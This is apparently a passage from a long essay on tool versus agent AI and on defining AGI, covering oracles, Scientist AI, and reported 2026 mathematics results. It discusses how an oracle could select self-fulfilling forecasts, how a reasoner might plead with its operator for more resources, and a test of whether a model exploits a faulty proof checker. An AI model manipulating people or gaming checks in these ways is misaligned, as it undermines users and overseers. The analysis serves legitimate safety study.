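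| Published forecast | What depositors do | True chance of failure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leave their money in | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | Withdraw it | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are correct once published, but the second has about one ninth of the expected error, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. An oracle that chose the forecast with the lowest expected error would therefore announce 99% and destroy the bank, even with no motive to harm it. Requiring the oracle to be accurate would not prevent this, because the 99% forecast is accurate.

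### Having effects and choosing them

An oracle could also cause the bank run without choosing to. Suppose it publishes forecasts for many similar banks, and after each year its developers adjust its forecast to match the share that failed. If the forecast starts at 20%, 10% of the banks will fail and the forecast will settle at 10%. If it starts at 60% by mistake, 99% will fail and it will settle at 99%. The oracle causes the failures in the second case, but it never compares the two possible futures or selects its forecast to bring one about.

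Almost anything people read can affect what they do. A thermometer makes people put on coats, but it would show the same temperature if they went out without them. Kenton and colleagues propose their definition as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something, which it can be doing only if it would adapt when its influence changed. The test is easy to apply to the stubborn brother, because the true answer stays the same whatever he does. It is harder to apply to performative questions, where giving an answer can change which answer is true. If depositors react differently to a forecast, the true answer changes too, so even a forecaster that aims only for accuracy will change its forecast. A better sign that a forecaster is trying to influence people is which forecast it picks when more than one would come true.

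*Tools versus agents* describes an extreme case of selecting answers for their effects. An AI that only lists options for people to choose from might predict how they will react to the list and keep revising it accordingly, until it contains one option so attractive that nobody could refuse it. Although this system only writes a list, it chooses the list for what it will make people do.

A system can also learn to select for effects even when its designers tried to prevent this. Some researchers worried that an article recommender might push people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work if developers build the model from records of past clicks, because those records already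 reflect how articles change people's opinions. If people started to react differently, the records would change, then the model, and then the recommendations, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people.

According to Bengio and colleagues, current general-purpose AI is trained mainly to predict how a text continues and to give answers that human raters like. Because a rater's approval is an effect on a reader, the second objective selects answers partly for their effects, even if the finished chatbot never plans anything. The trained predictor is therefore more likely to remain a tool if its developers rewarded it for accuracy rather than approval.

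## Whether general intelligence needs agency

The trained predictor is possible only if developers can bring a system to expert level in every subject without making it an agent. If they can't, every generally intelligent oracle is a restricted agent, and tools in Bostrom's sense can only be narrow. People who think it is impossible, or at least unlikely, argue from how systems learn about causes, how they solve hard problems, and what companies find worth building.

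### Learning what causes what

The argument from causes has four steps:

1. A general intelligence must be able to predict what would happen if someone did something, as well as what usually happens.
2. Observation alone can't teach it this, because different causes can leave identical records.
3. Intervening, which means doing the thing and seeing what follows, can.
4. So a general intelligence must be able to act.

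The second step is right, and a system that only observes can make large errors. Suppose that 100 washing machines have stopped with water in the drum, 50 because of a broken pump and 50 because of a blocked filter. An experienced repairer listens to each machine, replaces the pump if it rattles, cleans the filter if it doesn't, and fixes all 100. The records list the repairs but not the sounds. Every new pump in the records fixed the machine, so a predictor trained only on them would give a new pump a 100% chance of working in any such machine, although the true chance is 50% for a machine that nobody has listened to.

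*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this error affects models that imitate experts. When the model writes "replace the pump", it treats its own words as if the expert had written them, and infers that the pump is broken. The paper calls this an "auto-suggestive delusion". The model avoids it by treating its own action as an intervention, which is evidence about what happens next but not about the hidden cause, in this case whether the pump is broken. In the notation of causal theory, P(broken | replaced) is 100%, while P(broken | do(replace)) is 50%. The paper shows that supervised training can teach a model this difference if a teacher who knows the hidden cause corrects the model's own choices.

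The fourth step is the weak one, because somebody has to intervene but it doesn't have to be the learner. If the records included a trial in which repairers chose between pump and filter by tossing a coin, anyone reading them could learn that a new pump works about half the time. Most people know that vaccines prevent measles, though they have never run a trial. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained systems only on records of others experimenting. They found that the systems had learned how to experiment and could use this to discover causal links that were absent from their training.

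*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) is also sometimes cited to support the argument that general intelligence needs agency. In it, Richens and Everitt prove that any agent which does nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a repairer tries the filter first, but switches to trying the pump first once broken pumps become common enough. How common they are when the repairer switches reveals what the repairer expects from each repair. The theorem shows that deciding well after such changes requires causal knowledge, but not that anything with causal knowledge must be an agent. Its "decisions" also include diagnoses and other predictions that affect only the system's own score.

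The argument that general intelligence needs agency still has some force for questions that nobody has investigated, since there are no records to read. A system that only answers questions would have to ask a person to run the experiment, and the person might forget to report a relevant detail. This makes learning slower and less reliable, but not impossible. A senior scientist who designs experiments and leaves the bench work to assistants learns in much the same way.

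### Choosing what to think about

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that thinks well is already an agent. Hard problems have too many possible solutions for any system to check them all, so a good problem solver has to decide which line of thought to pursue, when to give it up, what to look up and how long to continue. It gets better at these decisions by learning which ones led to good results, just as an agent learns which actions do. On this view, a system that never learns to choose its own computations will think less well.

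Suppose a system has two hours to prove a theorem. Method A has a 30% chance of working in its first hour and, if that fails, a 10% chance in its second. Method B has a 20% chance in its first hour. If the system spends both hours on A, it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. If it tries A and then B, it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. A system that switches after an hour is planning ahead and choosing by expected results, as an agent does under most definitions.

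One can accept all of this and still deny that the system pursues anything in the world, because every option in the example is a computation, and the choice between them depends on whether a proof turns up. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which actions would work best, and they treat both planning and the search for an explanation as optimization problems. On their account, a system can search very hard for the best explanation without searching for the best way to change anything.

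The safety of this separation depends on which options the search can consider. A third hour or a faster computer would also raise the chance of a proof, but a system that can only choose between method A and method B will never consider asking for either. A system that searches over anything it might write, and that knows it has an operator, could discover that a moving plea for more time is the best next step, because its calculation doesn't favor mathematics over pleading. Branwen's argument therefore shows that a strong thinker needs something like agency over its own thoughts. It also gives a reason to monitor the separation, but it doesn't show that the separation must fail.

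### What gets built

Branwen also argues that agents will beat tools in the market because they don't have to wait for a person to read each answer, act on it and report back. Suppose a project takes 40 steps, and a tool needs 10 seconds to recommend each one. If the user takes 10 minutes to carry out a step and describe the result, the project takes almost seven hours, 98% of it spent waiting for the user. An agent that carries out each step in another 10 seconds finishes in under 14 minutes. Branwen expects companies that keep a person in the loop to lose customers to companies that don't, so the most capable systems will be agents.

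Recent work supports the premise that agents are more useful. Genewein and colleagues note that current AI systems have converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. A person relaying each edit could not have kept up. Bengio and colleagues, who want developers to change course, agree that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems.

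But this argument is about what people will build, not what general intelligence requires. The agent that finishes in 14 minutes could even contain the same model as the oracle, as the predictor in a loop does. Even if the prediction about the market came true, the trained predictor could still be possible, though rare.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute about tool AI became prominent in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organization that later became MIRI. He objected, among other things, that the organization worried about agents and had neglected tools, which he considered safer. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but does not act to make anyone follow them.

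Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by their last step. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives, and the user decides. He thought that a general intelligence could work as a tool, and that such a tool would be extremely useful, especially for working out how to build a safe agent.

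Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*, arguing that a driver can check a route because only a few of its consequences matter, such as time, distance and tolls, and the driver already knows which. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy has far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the tool has to select the ones that matter to people. Getting a system to identify what matters to people is the same difficult problem that made agents dangerous, so building a tool instead doesn't avoid it. The user can still reject the plan, but that is little protection if the report leaves out the reason to reject it.

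This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's claim about safety, but it hardly counts against the claim that a tool could be generally intelligent, because Yudkowsky's worry depends on the tool being very good at making plans. Karnofsky's tool is also less clearly a non-agent than the comparison with Google Maps suggests, because it searches for the action with the highest score. That search is already most of what an agent does, and anyone who connects the tool's output to controls that carry out the action has an agent. A system that only makes predictions, and doesn't try to increase any quantity, would be further from agency than Karnofsky's tool.

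### General ability spread over many services

Eric Drexler questioned both sides' assumption that general ability would come in a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited task, such as translating a contract, designing a circuit or testing a program, with limited time and resources, and then stops. Some services develop new services, so when no existing service can do a task, they produce one that can.

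Some of the services might be limited agents, but the collection needs no goal of its own, just as a city can be fed without anyone aiming to feed all of it. Drexler concludes that people could automate almost any task, including AI research, without building a single agent that can do everything.

Whether such a collection is an AGI depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. The AGI Society's warning against adding up the achievements of different systems applies to unrelated services, but much less to services that pass work among themselves and let a user send any request to one address. From outside, these would look like a single system, and Legg's team of searchers could test them as one. Chollet's framework is also favorable to counting the collection as an AGI, because the services that develop other services resemble his intelligent system, and their products resemble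 his skill programs. The result would depend on how much data and built-in knowledge the developing services needed for each new service.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, and one of their four routes to it involves large groups of cooperating AI agents. This is another reason to count groups of AI systems as possible AGIs, since it would be odd if a group could be a superintelligence but not an AGI.

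The doubts are practical. If each hand-over between services goes right 95% of the time, a task with five hand-overs succeeds 77% of the time and one with twenty only 36%. What one service learns about a customer may never reach the others, so the collection would have some of the memoryless predictor's problems. A project that lasts for months also needs something to track overall progress and reassign work when a service fails. If a person does this, the collection is less general than it seemed. If another service does it, that service has a broad, long-term aim and starts to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler would presumably reply that a coordinator can draw up a plan, submit it for approval and stop, but waiting for approval brings back the delay that Branwen expects the market to remove.

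### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for general ability without agency is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues set out in 2025. Later that year, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The proposal starts from the idea that understanding the world and acting on it are different abilities, which AI developers have combined because people have both. A scientist can study how agents behave, and on this view that work does not require agency.

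The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities that take every plausible theory into account. Suppose a washing machine has stopped working, and the world model gives a 60% probability to a blocked filter and 40% to a broken pump. Cleaning the filter has a 90% chance of fixing the machine if the filter is blocked, and a 5% chance if the pump is broken. The inference machine should then answer that cleaning the filter will work with probability (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.56, or 56%. A system that considered only the more likely theory would be overconfident, giving a probability of 90%.

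The system can use the same calculation to choose experiments. Suppose a healthy pump hums 90% of the time and a broken one 10%. If the owner listens and hears a hum, the probability of a blocked filter rises from 60% to (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93%. Checking whether the door light is on would leave it at 60%, because neither fault affects the light. The system can recommend listening simply because it is the more informative check. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery therefore doesn't require agents trained by reward. This is also an answer to the argument from causes, as long as somebody carries out the check.

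Scientist AI would also use human writing differently from a chatbot. A language model learns to produce sentences like the ones people write, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why people wrote them. If a seller writes that a machine's filter never needs cleaning, the system should allow for the possibility that the seller may be mistaken or want to make a sale, and assess separately whether the claim is true. This is supposed to let it understand deception without learning to deceive.

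Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why agency should not emerge in such a system:

- Its training objective doesn't depend on what its answers do in the real world, so it can't earn a better score by changing anything.
- The objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. A system at that solution has no freedom to pick among equally good answers for some other purpose.
- It can answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on anything. Asked about the bank whose depositors read its forecast, it would report the 10% chance of failure that applies when nobody panics.
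- It has no persistent loop, internal or external, in which a plan could build up from one answer to the next.
- Its starting assumptions favor simple theories, and a theory that includes a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without one.

The last reason relies on how Solomonoff induction weights theories. If a hidden agenda takes 20 extra bits to describe and explains nothing further, a theory that includes it gets about a millionth of the weight of the same theory without it. This is less reassuring when the theory with the agenda fits the data better, as it might for text written by people who had agendas.

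The main weakness of these guarantees is that they apply to a perfectly trained system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the single best solution may take a very large amount of computing, and that real systems would only approximate it. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing, which would make the system safer, whereas they think more computing makes agents less safe. But an approximation can be wrong in many ways, and a proof about the perfect system doesn't show which errors a real one will make.

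Branwen's argument applies here too. There are far too many theories to list, so the world model must learn which to construct. One method Bengio's group has worked on, the generative flow network, builds a theory piece by piece and learns to produce each theory with a frequency that roughly matches its probability. It chooses each piece, and it learns how to choose from a kind of reward. The choices stay inside the computation, but the design depends on their staying there as much as any other powerful reasoning system does.

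A system that answers as if it had no influence also doesn't tell users what will happen if they take its advice, which is often what they want to know. A government that asks how to prevent a bank run isn't helped by a description of a world in which nobody receives the answer. It can ask about a policy that people thought of, but then they have done part of the work themselves. Bengio and colleagues want technical safeguards, security measures and laws to stop malicious users from running the system in a loop as an agent.

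Scientist AI also has no persistent loop, so it resembles the memoryless predictor, which fits several definitions of AGI poorly. Its developers could retrain it on new data, but the lack of a loop, which helps keep it from becoming an agent, would still count against calling it an AGI.

### The October 2026 mathematics results

These arguments were largely theoretical until a capable system could be judged by its answers alone. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

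*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs. Within four days, 42% had complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

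The results matter here because almost all of them came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). For the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on computing. The average result in October took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, the total came to between $400,000 and $4 million.

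OpenAI said that one major result did not come from its standard procedure, so it isn't evidence of what a single prompt can do. In that result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie.

The other results are still strong evidence that a system can do original work at the highest level by answering questions. Nobody had to relay intermediate steps or give the model control of anything outside its own work. At least in mathematics, an oracle can do more than repeat what people already know, and difficult research doesn't require a large team of agents.

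An oracle's answers also have to be usable, and the papers were weaker in this respect. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz as saying that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI, with irrelevant citations and a central construction that was "some alien craziness". Moshkovitz had to ask GPT-6 Astra to put together a clear statement of one step from claims scattered through the paper. Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. An obscure proof is still useful if Lean can confirm it, but a reader would have no basis for judging an equally obscure medical recommendation.

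### Breadth and hidden goals

The results covered a wide range of mathematics, and no chess engine has comparable breadth. Aaronson picks out a faster way to multiply whole numbers, a proof that randomness doesn't help programs with very little memory, and a solution to a problem about quantum computers that he had helped pose in 2007. The solution was the opposite of what most experts expected.

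The release is no evidence either way outside mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the model could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". The second description goes too far for a system that can work across so many fields of mathematics, but Marcus is right that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check the answers, so developers can generate as much practice material as they like. Mathematics also requires no experiments, so the results do not test the argument from causes, and a system that can prove theorems in every branch of number theory might still be unable to work out why a washing machine won't drain.

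Marcus also complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the failure rate nor the procedure. The figure of 4,000 problems largely resolves the first complaint, but the second still holds. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained hints.

More importantly for the dispute about agency, answering a single prompt can involve many steps. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the company describes the system as an AI agent. In three hours, the model may have tried and dropped many approaches, and Marcus asks whether it wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. If it went back and forth, it was a predictor in a loop whose only environment was a proof checker, though it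 looked like an oracle to the person who typed the question. Either way, the results fit Branwen's view that hard thinking involves a long series of choices, but they don't show whether those choices served any goal beyond finding a proof.

They also do not show that developers can reach this level by training a system only to predict. OpenAI has not described how it trained the model, and a restricted agent that had learned to pursue goals could have produced the same 722 papers. An examiner with access to the model could learn more by changing the consequences of its answers, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the cheese. For example, the examiner might tell the model that the proof checker has a fault and will accept a certain invalid step. A model that only tries to find correct proofs would carry on as before, while one that had learned to get its proofs accepted might use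 the step.

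## Whether restricting a system to answers changes what it is

The model behind OpenAI's 722 papers may have been a capable agent whose operators only let it send back proofs. Suppose that a system like this would qualify as an AGI if it were free to act. A short argument concludes that it still qualifies when it isn't:

1. Whether a system is an AGI depends on what it can do.
2. Restricting a system to answers changes only what it may do.
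3. So an AGI that its operators restrict to answers is still an AGI.

One appealing view is that restricting a system to answering questions doesn't make it less intelligent. Suppose a scientist locked in a room can only reply to letters about bridges, diseases and contracts, and her replies are excellent. She can't inspect a bridge or examine a patient, but few people would say that being locked in made her less intelligent.

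Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to systems that were AGIs before anyone restricted them. It can't show that the trained predictor is an AGI, because that system never had a wider range of actions for its operators to restrict. The argument also depends on the word "can", which has more than one meaning.

### General and specific abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how and done it many times, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires a racquet, a ball and a place to stand.

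If "can" refers to specific abilities, the second premise is false, since locking the scientist's door takes many of them away. If "can" refers to general abilities, the premise is much more plausible. Definitions of AGI need the general sense, because otherwise a system would stop being an AGI whenever someone unplugged its network cable.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two exact copies of a system have the same narrow abilities, so if general intelligence is a narrow ability, a ban imposed on one copy from outside can't take it away.

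The first premise fits most of the definitions, including the one by Morris and colleagues, which is based on what a system could do rather than on whether it is deployed. It doesn't fit definitions based on profits or work actually done, because a ban on acting can reduce both.

Many philosophers reserve "ability" for agents. In the encyclopedia's usage, speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not, because understanding isn't an action. If only agents have abilities, a tool with no goals would have none, and the first premise would exclude it because of a choice of vocabulary. Using "disposition" instead avoids this. Philosophers use that word for what a thing would do in given conditions, and it applies to objects as well as agents.

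### Packing material and keys

A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest theory is that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break, and most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility without removing it. The restricted agent's ban seems to work the same way. It prevents the agent from booking a repairer but leaves in place everything that would produce the booking.

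Some philosophers disagree about the glass. Sungho Choi, for example, holds that a wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, the restricted agent isn't disposed to book repairers, only to book them when nobody forbids it. The agent still differs from a system that would fail to book one even with permission, so a definition of AGI can refer to what a system is disposed to do when permitted.

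A harder case is a key's ability to open a particular front door, which it loses if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Some dispositions therefore seem to depend on surroundings. Whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI also depends partly on its surroundings, because it could stop outperforming people at most valuable work if the economy shifted toward work it does badly. General intelligence as psychologists understand it seems more like fragility, since moving people to another town doesn't change how well they reason.

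Another objection comes from the philosopher Randolph Clarke, who argues that if something outside my control would stop me from acting, it isn't up to me whether I use my capacity, even if I still have it. This is true of the restricted agent, because its operators decide whether it acts. The objection matters for a definition that requires a system to direct itself in practice, as the Charter may, but not for one based only on how capable the system is.

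### Four kinds of restriction

So far the argument has treated "restricted to answers" as one condition, but it can describe at least four, and a different version of the scientist's story illustrates each:

- **Permission.** The door is open, but she has orders to stay inside and answer letters.
- **Interface.** The door is locked, and a letter slot is her only contact with the outside.
- **Memory.** A drug makes her forget each letter as soon as she has answered it.
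- **Training.** She grew up in the room, and her teachers taught her only to answer letters.

A restriction on permission leaves the ability intact, so the argument holds. Examiners can confirm this by lifting the ban in a safe trial. The philosopher Romy Jaster's theory of ability suggests how to interpret the result. In simplified form, it holds that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to do the thing. Suppose the restricted agent completes 92 of 100 bookings in the trial and none of another 100 with the ban in force. Its overall success rate of 46% is a poor description of what it can do, because the banned attempts measure the operators' rule and so aren't relevant. The eight failures in the trial don't count for much, because an agent can have an ability and still fail occasionally, as a good golfer sometimes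 misses an easy putt.

The argument mostly holds for the interface too. Philosophers of practical knowledge discuss a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach others to ski, and many conclude that the instructor still knows how to ski. An oracle that can explain every step of a booking is in a similar position. If it books correctly as soon as someone gives it a web browser, it probably had the general ability already.

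But a system that can do a task after it gets a new connection may not have had that ability before. Imagine two systems that have never used a mouse. One hits 95% of its targets on the first day. The other hits 10%, and reaches 95% only after 50,000 practice attempts. The second system could learn to use a mouse, but it couldn't use one when it was an oracle. An examiner who allows practice before the test would miss this difference.

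Restricting memory is less like packing a glass, because removing the restriction doesn't recover what the system would have learned. Suppose the operators of the restricted agent and the memoryless predictor lift their restrictions after a year. If the agent has kept its memory, it can immediately use what it learned from a year of questions. The predictor can start to remember, but it has kept nothing from that year. It may have had the capacity to learn all along, but someone who could learn Portuguese but hasn't can't translate a contract from it. If the developers never built a lasting memory store, the predictor lacked even that capacity.

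The argument is therefore much weaker for a definition that includes learning over time, as most do. It still works for a fixed task that fits within one question. The scientist who takes the drug can prove a theorem as well as before if she finishes before she posts the reply.

The second premise is most likely to fail when it comes to training, because training determines what a system can do as well as what it may do. If nobody taught the trained predictor to act, any ability it lacks was never learned, so there is no restriction to lift. Similarly, the scientist who grew up in the room might be brilliant but unable to cross a road because she never learned how.

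Developers might also take an agent that can act and train it to refuse. An example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer suggests that this could remove an ability. Lehrer imagines someone offered a bowl of candy who has such a horror of small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he can't bring himself to choose one. He would take one if he chose to, but he is still unable to take one. A psychological obstacle can therefore remove an ability as effectively as a physical one.

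Philosophers who accept that something inside an object can mask its dispositions would describe trained refusal differently. A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin is harmless to someone who swallows it whole, but it still contains the poison. Whether training masked a particular model's ability or removed it is partly a factual question. The ability survived if a few examples of permitted action restore expert performance, and it was removed if the model has to learn almost from the beginning.

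### The predictor in a loop

The predictor in a loop seems to show that the trained predictor could act all along. The program that runs the loop is simple and contains no knowledge of washing machines, repairers or calendars. If the program takes up two kilobytes and the model a terabyte, the program is one part in 500 million of the whole, which seems too small to have supplied the ability to act.

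Size proves little, though, because a small part can be essential. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever something is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if someone touched it, but until then it is dead. Similarly, a predictor that would act if someone connected it to a program may still be unable to act now.

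However, Martin's device works by changing the wire, while the loop leaves the model as it was. David Lewis's story of a styrofoam dish may be a closer comparison. The dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it, but it isn't fragile, because the listener breaks it. If a predictor answers "call a repairer" and a clever assistant finds the number, negotiates a price and reschedules after a cancellation, the assistant has most of the ability. The predictor has most of it if the assistant only dials the digits and reads out the predictor's sentences.

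For a bare loop, then, it is reasonable to say that the predictor could already choose suitable actions, but that only the combined system can carry out a long task, because without the program nothing would happen after the first answer.

Examiners could test this division by putting different predictors into the same program and the same predictor into different programs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in three imaginary sets of results. The "bare" program only relays messages, while the "elaborate" one also contains strategies written by its designers.

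| What the results suggest | Strong predictor, bare program | Strong predictor, elaborate program | Weak predictor, bare program | Weak predictor, elaborate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is mostly the predictor's | 80 | 84 | 5 | 9 |
| The ability is mostly the program's | 10 | 85 | 8 | 83 |
| The ability needs both | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10 |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better in a simple loop than earlier models had, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. It did better still with a harness that kept its reasoning, so the surrounding program matters too. These scores don't settle the question for a model trained only to predict and answer, because the models tested had other training as well. A decisive experiment would need to take a model that had never learned to act, run it in a bare loop, and test it on its first attempts.

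### The verdicts so far

The table below shows the results for the four test cases. "If the ban lifts" means examiners may suspend the operators' rule during the test, and "with its program" means examiners count the loop as part of the system.

| Definition | Restricted agent | Trained predictor | Memoryless predictor | Predictor in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter (toy scores, no threshold) | 0.35, or 0.45 if the ban lifts | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 with its program, otherwise 0.35 |
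| ARC Prize | Possibly, if it learns as efficiently as people | Possibly, on the same condition | Probably not | Strongest case of the four |
| OpenAI Charter | Only if "autonomous" describes a capacity | No | No | Probably, if physical work doesn't count |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI, if the ban lifts | Depends on the pass mark and the share of interactive tasks | Probably not | Expert AGI, with its program |
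| Legg's Minimal AGI | Yes, if the ban lifts | Depends on whether being unable to start anything is a cognitive failure | No | Probably, with its program |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Up to 100%, if it has memory and the ban lifts | 99%, so narrowly no | 88% or 89%, so no | Up to 100%, with its program |
| Burnell and colleagues (no threshold) | Same profile as the trained predictor while the ban holds | Possible gaps in producing actions and in remembering to act at a set time | The same gaps, and no memory of earlier events | Could fill the gaps, with its program and a clock |

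Many of these entries depend on a condition that the definition leaves open. Legg's search team, for instance, would have to decide whether to lift a ban before it could say whether a restricted agent had failed a task.

### Requiring a definition to take a position

Aguilera Briones's 2026 framework, DAF-AGI, rates definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent judges decide whether a particular system qualifies. One of its five scored criteria is that a definition should state whether it requires autonomy, excludes it or grades it. On this criterion, a definition that accepts prompted answers as sufficient can score as high as one that requires a system to have its own goals. A definition that doesn't address autonomy scores low, because a judge can't tell whether answers given on request should count.

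The framework rates five kinds of definition, each through one example:

| Example | Rating for its position on autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | High | Grades autonomy on a separate scale |
| OpenAI Charter | Partial | Names autonomy but gives no condition that a judge could check |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Partial | Implies that autonomy isn't required but doesn't say so |
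| Chollet | Partial | Implies that autonomy isn't required but doesn't say so |
| "Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks" | Low | Doesn't address autonomy |

Only the last example contains no position at all, and Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrasings instead of taking it from one author. But judges have to infer a position from three of the other four, and the Charter's rating shows that using the word "autonomous" isn't enough. These are one person's ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree.

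The criterion would help with the restricted agent but wouldn't settle every case in the table of verdicts. Morris and colleagues get the highest rating, yet their verdict on the trained predictor still depends on a pass mark that they decline to set. A definition can also address autonomy without specifying whether a system may lose its memory between questions. To settle all four cases, a definition would need to specify its test conditions too. For example, it could allow examiners to lift bans and connect ordinary tools but not to retrain the system, and require the system to keep its own memories for a month.

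### A legal definition based on generality

The EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" without reference to autonomy. *Recital 97*, one of the act's explanatory paragraphs, distinguishes such a model from an "AI system". A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can serve as a component of many other products. The definition doesn't require human-level performance, so a model can qualify without being anywhere near AGI.

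The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A model is classified the same way whether customers can download it or can only send it requests over the internet. This resembles the restriction argument, because classification depends on the model's range and not on how people reach it. The resemblance is limited, because the phrase concerns how a model is sold, not bans on what it may do.

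The European Commission's guidelines use training compute as a rough indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, but breadth takes priority. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images, even if its training compute passed the threshold. They treat language generation as a strong sign of generality. The models in all four test cases would easily qualify, including the one in the memoryless predictor, since the definition doesn't mention memory.

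Autonomy appears only in the definition of an AI system, which covers machines designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and so could include a system with very little. The definition lists predictions and recommendations as outputs, as well as decisions, so an oracle with a screen and a keyboard would probably count. A system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the memoryless predictor could also count.

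The EU AI Act treats the four restrictions similarly. Adding a user interface to a model creates an AI system without changing the model, whereas further training can produce a new model. On this approach, the predictor in a loop is a new system built around an old model, and there is no need to decide whether the system or the model is really the agent.

The law departs from the restriction argument in one respect, because its definition, as quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. The same model can therefore become a general-purpose model in law on the day it goes on sale, although its abilities haven't changed. This is reasonable for a law, which is meant to establish who owes duties to whom, but it would be odd in a definition of intelligence.

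### Whether to drop the label

If the verdicts depend so heavily on unstated conditions, it may be better to stop using the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues, comes close to recommending this. It argues against making AGI the central goal of research, so one could accept its conclusion and still use the term to classify systems.

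The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they have the same goal. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a promise of generality to put off deciding what a system is for. For example, a company could announce that it was building AGI without deciding whether a system that only answers questions would count. Its investors, engineers and regulators could then each assume something different for years.

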